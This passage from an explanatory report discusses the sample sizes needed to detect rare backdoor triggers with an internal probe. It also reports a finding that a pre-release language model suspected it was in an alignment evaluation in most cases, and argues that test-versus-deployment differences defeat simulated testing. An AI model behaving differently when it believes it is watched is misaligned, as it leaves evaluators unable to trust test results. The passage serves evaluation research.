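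Access to the system's internals can help. Srivastava considers a probe that detects the trigger from inside the system with known accuracy. If the probe is right 90% of the time, whether or not the trigger is present, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the real risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but they must include samples from real operation. For an error of one in a million, the same formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, so the probe's guarantee doesn't help with very rare failures.

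These are worst-case results, and Srivastava states that they don't show such triggers exist in ordinary trained systems. There is more direct evidence that some language models suspect when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested could behave differently as a result, though it may not.

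If a system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, more simulated runs only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Paired real tests reveal the difference only if the system can't tell them from ordinary use. Otherwise, the first valid evidence comes from monitoring the system after release.
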